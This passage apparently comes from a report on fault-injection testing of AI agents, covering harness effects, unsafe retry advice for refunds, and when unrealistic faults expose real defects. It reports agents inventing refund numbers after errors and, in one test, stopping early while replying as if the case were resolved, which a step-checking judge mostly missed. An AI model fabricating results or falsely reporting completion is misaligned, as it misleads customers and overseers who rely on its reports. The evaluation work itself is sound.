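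Details unrelated to tool failures can have larger effects. In a test with a coding agent, the new version seemed to reduce success by 67 points even when no fault occurred. This happened because the models miscopied folder names containing Korean characters, and the difference disappeared after the researchers renamed the folders. On ToolMaze tasks without faults, Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% in the researchers' engine and 24% in another.

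A fault-injection result therefore applies to a model in a particular harness. Testers should record the exact text the model received and where it appeared in the conversation. They should reproduce a weakness in at least one other harness before attributing it to the model. The models in this study are smaller or older than current frontier models. Frontier models may be less sensitive to where an error appears, but this needs to be tested.

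Changes to the harness can also create new risks. The note for temporary errors says that retrying "is expected to succeed". This is dangerous advice when the response from issue_refund is lost, because the refund may already have gone through and a retry could issue a second one. The researchers used read-only and benchmark tools, and they recommend limiting such advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

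### When an unrealistic fault reveals a real defect

A common defense of fault injection is that an artificial fault can reveal a real defect, even if many injected faults would never occur in practice. Suppose issue_refund returns an error code that no payment service uses, and the agent responds by inventing a refund number. No error message justifies inventing a refund number, so the agent may well do the same after a real timeout.

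This reply holds if a competent agent could have done better with the information and tools available. SSCBench applies a strict version of this rule by requiring that the agent be able to reach the contradicting evidence. In one experiment, SSCBench altered the reservation record to match the false confirmation. Agents then adopted the false confirmation in all 56 runs, up from 47, but the additional adoptions reveal no defect in the agents because the record now supported the false claim.

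The defect must also occur without the unrealistic detail. The tester can check this by repeating the run with an error the real service has returned. If the agent invents a refund number again, the made-up error code has exposed a real defect. But if the agent handles every real error correctly, the original failure is little evidence of a problem that would affect the shop's customers. The same caution applies to an error that exists only because a simulator is wrong.

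Even when both conditions hold, the test shows only that the defect exists, not how often it will affect customers. The paper on the MCP experiment describes even its GitHub-based mixture of faults as a stress profile, not an estimate of how often tools fail.

Artificial failures can also make a detector look better than it is. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 refund-desk cases without injected faults. A rule-based checker found failures in 13, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops, but it caught only 6 of these 13. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case, a kind of failure the injector had never produced.
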